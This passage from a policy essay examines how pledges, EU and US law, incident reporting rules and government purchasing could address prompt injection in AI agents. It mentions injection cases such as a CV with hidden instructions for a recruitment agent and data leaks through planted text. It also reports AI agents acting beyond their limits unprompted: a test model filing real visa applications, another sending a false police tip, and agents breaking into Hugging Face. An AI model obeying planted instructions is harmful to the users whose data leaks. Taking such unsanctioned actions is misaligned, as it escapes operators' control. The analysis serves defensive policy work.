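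Past pledges have mostly fallen short. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal in 1984, the American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no explicit penalties for members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had been improving their environmental record more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their image.

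AI companies' own record on pledges is mixed. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them made voluntary safety and security commitments to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. Some companies may have done work they didn't publish, especially on security, but buyers could not have known about it.

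Specific promises are also easier to enforce. American law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this ban against companies that made false claims about security. In 2020 it accused the video service Zoom of falsely telling users that their calls had end-to-end encryption. Zoom settled and agreed to set up a security programme, but paid no fine, because the FTC can rarely impose one for a first offence of this kind. The FTC could bring a similar case against a vendor that falsely says its agent always asks before emailing a stranger, but it would find it much harder to show that a vendor had broken a promise to make a "good-faith effort".

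A pledge on prompt injection could work if it named the test, required every signatory to publish its result on the same day, and removed any that didn't. Large customers could then compare the results, and the FTC could check a specific claim. Companies could still decline to sign, and those whose models are most vulnerable to injection would have the most reason to.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

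The Cyber Resilience Act leaves makers no such choice. It sets security requirements for products with digital elements, meaning most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A maker that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €250 million, far more than the vendor in the worked example saves by spending too little.

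The maker must assess the product's risks and design it accordingly. Several of the detailed requirements fit agents well. A product must have secure default settings, keep data confidential, expose as little as possible to attack and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The maker must then fix flaws without delay for as long as people are expected to use the product, normally at least five years. After releasing a fix, it must publicly tell users what was wrong and how serious it was. The makers of the three GitHub agents did not do this.

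The Act also bans products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Because the requirements depend on the risk assessment, regulators are more likely to apply the ban to particular weaknesses, such as an approved web service that forwards data to anyone. A strict reading would rule out every agent, since models are known to sometimes obey planted instructions. If the technical standards that spell out the requirements don't include attacks by adaptive testers, a maker could comply fully and still sell an agent that is easy to hijack.

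The larger gap is that the Act covers products but generally leaves services, such as a chatbot that people use through a web page, to other laws. A browser such as ChatGPT Atlas counts as a product, and the Act also covers any of the maker's own servers that the product needs to work. Browsers are on the Act's list of "important" products, whose makers can assess their own compliance only if they follow approved standards.

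A model that a vendor rents out through an API probably falls outside the Act for the same reason. If a software company builds that model into an app it sells, it must choose its components carefully, so it has a reason to ask how well the model resists prompt injection. But the online shop built its support agent for its own use and never sold it. Neither the shop nor its model vendor would have any duty to the 20,000 customers under the Act, although the shop must still protect their data under the GDPR.

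### What makers must already report

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers must report severe security incidents on a similar timetable, and must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on sale, so makers can't wait until 2027 to comply.

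A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. EchoLeak would not have qualified, because researchers found it and Microsoft saw no sign of an attack. The Grok leak that Adversa AI reported might not have qualified either, even after eleven weeks. The breach at the coding assistant Cline probably would have counted as a severe incident, because an intruder added an unwanted program to software that people then downloaded, but it happened seven months before the rules applied.

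This threshold keeps authorities from receiving thousands of reports about clever prompts. But it also means a company that keeps poor records, and so never finds evidence of a theft, has less to report than one that looks carefully.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform package that would let companies report incidents under several EU laws through one portal. The package would not change the Act's dates.

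### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets security requirements that depend on what an AI system does. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit, must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The Act mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which include a CV with hidden instructions for a recruitment agent to rank the applicant first. An ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk, even if it can read a lot of private mail.

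EU legislators agreed to postpone the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will generally satisfy the AI Act's as well.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to test their models with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks and protect the models themselves. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Systemic risks are those that could cause harm on a large scale. An injection that spread between thousands of companies' agents might qualify, but the theft of one shop's records would not. The duty to protect the models is mostly about preventing theft of the models,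 which is a different problem from prompt injection.

### Whether California's SB 53 covers injection

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that lawmakers don't yet know which rules would work, so the law makes companies disclose evidence about risks and lets the government check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

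SB 53 rarely covers prompt injection. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The incidents that companies must report mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to state officials, even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold. A planted email that costs a shop and its customers $3 million would fall far below it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic has since proposed a bill with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion, which would also exclude ordinary injection.

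The method could still work for smaller harms. A state could require large vendors to publish their attack success rates, with and without safeguards, and penalise false statements about those rates, as SB 53 does for statements about catastrophic risk. This would cost little for vendors that already run the tests.

| Rule | Would it apply to data theft through injection? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
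| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Yes, for products, once there is evidence of a real attack | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, security | Yes, for products, but probably not for rented models or a company's own agents | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but only in listed uses | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, most powerful models | Only if the harm could be very widespread | Since August 2025 |
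| SB 53 | Almost never | Since January 2026 |

### The October demand for disclosure

American federal policy on incident reports developed quickly in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and nobody had attacked it. In response, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident.

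The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of agents. The guidance separates two kinds of event, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that defeat its operator's limits. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its data. An event doesn't count as a control incident if an attacker directed the agent, for instance through prompt injection.

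The distinction makes sense because the two failures need different fixes. If a model ignored its limits, the developer has to find out why, but if it obeyed a stranger's instructions, the developer has to make it better at recognising them. However, the distinction leaves injection among ordinary cybersecurity reports, where it may be hard to find. Those reports usually record what an attacker stole, but investigators studying injection also need the model's version, the planted text, the agent's permissions and any safeguard that failed. Michael's system could collect all of this if it gave injection its own category.

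The guidance also encourages companies to report near-misses, meaning events that could easily have become incidents. These reports would be especially useful for prompt injection because blocked attacks show what real attackers are trying. Insurers, who have almost no claims to learn from, could use the reports to estimate how often attackers try.

### The November proposal to limit liability

The task force tried a softer approach a month later, when officials at a White House meeting on 12 November recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reports of critical incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* attributes this account to an administration official, who said existing standards for taking action might be discouraging companies from sharing information.

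Press accounts differ on who the protection covers. Emergent describes it as covering AI companies. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a discussion about having banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks that use AI. If the protection covers only organisations that suffer attacks, a bank could safely report that someone had hijacked its agent through prompt injection, but the vendor would have no new reason to reveal that it had known about the weakness.

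Either way, the proposal concerns penalties from regulators. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it would stop victims from suing, and agencies could not take away that right by themselves.

### Candour against deterrence

Suppose a vendor discovers that a thief has used its agent to steal customers' files. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that regulators will find out and fine it $5 million, so silence costs it $500,000 on average. Reporting the theft costs the full $5 million, so the vendor stays silent. Waiving the fine for companies that report would remove that reason to stay silent, but it would also remove the expected $500,000 loss, which was part of the vendor's reason to prevent leaks.

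Regulators can reduce the penalty for companies that report themselves instead of waiving it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that this can get offenders to report without weakening deterrence. If the vendor owes $450,000 for a theft it reports and $5 million if it is caught hiding one, reporting costs slightly less than the expected fine for staying silent, and a theft still costs the vendor nearly as much as before. A complete waiver makes sense only if even a small fine would stop companies from reporting.

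That may well be true, because companies worry about lawsuits as well as fines. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff wants to prove. A 2022 American law on critical infrastructure keeps mandatory incident reports out of court but lets victims use the company's underlying records, so the company can still be held liable for its conduct. The safe harbours for civil suits discussed earlier would go further and protect the company itself.

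American aviation has offered limited protection for reporting mistakes since 1976. Pilots can report confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and have filed well over a million reports. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. The same rules for prompt injection would protect a vendor that promptly reported an unfamiliar attack, but not one that knowingly left a leak open, as xAI did with Grok.

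In the United States, the November proposal would do little to weaken deterrence at present, because federal regulators have hardly any rules on injection to enforce. For the same reason, it may not make vendors much more candid, since they have more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity. The proposal would become worse for the public if Congress passed binding rules and agencies kept renewing the waiver. Any protection should therefore expire, and a company should get it only if it also warns the people whose data it lost.

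A company can't report what it hasn't noticed. One of Anthropic's test models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, again without an attacker, and the company detected it only in late September. A deadline that starts on detection doesn't make a company look sooner, and a theft through injection can be even harder to spot. GovAI adds that under current systems, a report doesn't reliably lead to an independent investigation. Without one, the government may learn only the company's version of events.

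### Government purchasing

A government can also put security requirements into its own contracts. If an agency required resistance to prompt injection, the vendor would probably sell the same improved model to everyone else, so the agency would be paying for some of the protection that private customers don't buy individually.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google asked for 47 cents. At those prices, the vendors evidently wanted the government as a customer for reasons other than revenue, such as getting its staff used to their products and reassuring private buyers. Agencies could have used that leverage to ask for test results as well as a discount.

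Federal contracts also make false promises riskier for vendors. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly deceives the federal government can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the deception can receive part of the money. In 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, paid $9.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had sold agencies machines with security weaknesses while saying they met security standards. A vendor that misstated its prompt injection results to win a federal contract would run the same risk, which is much greater than the one Zoom faced for misleading the public.

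In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a general requirement that software suppliers attest to following secure practices, and let each agency decide what to ask for. But the defence law for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI that addresses "adversarial prompt injection", and to develop security requirements for the AI companies it buys from. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will require public buyers to consider its security requirements when they buy products it covers.

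A useful contract could include the standard of care proposed earlier. It should also specify whether the test results apply to the model alone or to the finished agent, since agencies often build their own agents. Large agencies have the resources to repeat the tests, and smaller ones could share results instead of each testing the same model.

Such requirements would add to the cost of bidding, which large vendors can bear more easily than small ones. Agencies may also be tempted to waive them for a model that is better than its rivals at everything else. A vendor that expects a waiver has little reason to spend money meeting them.
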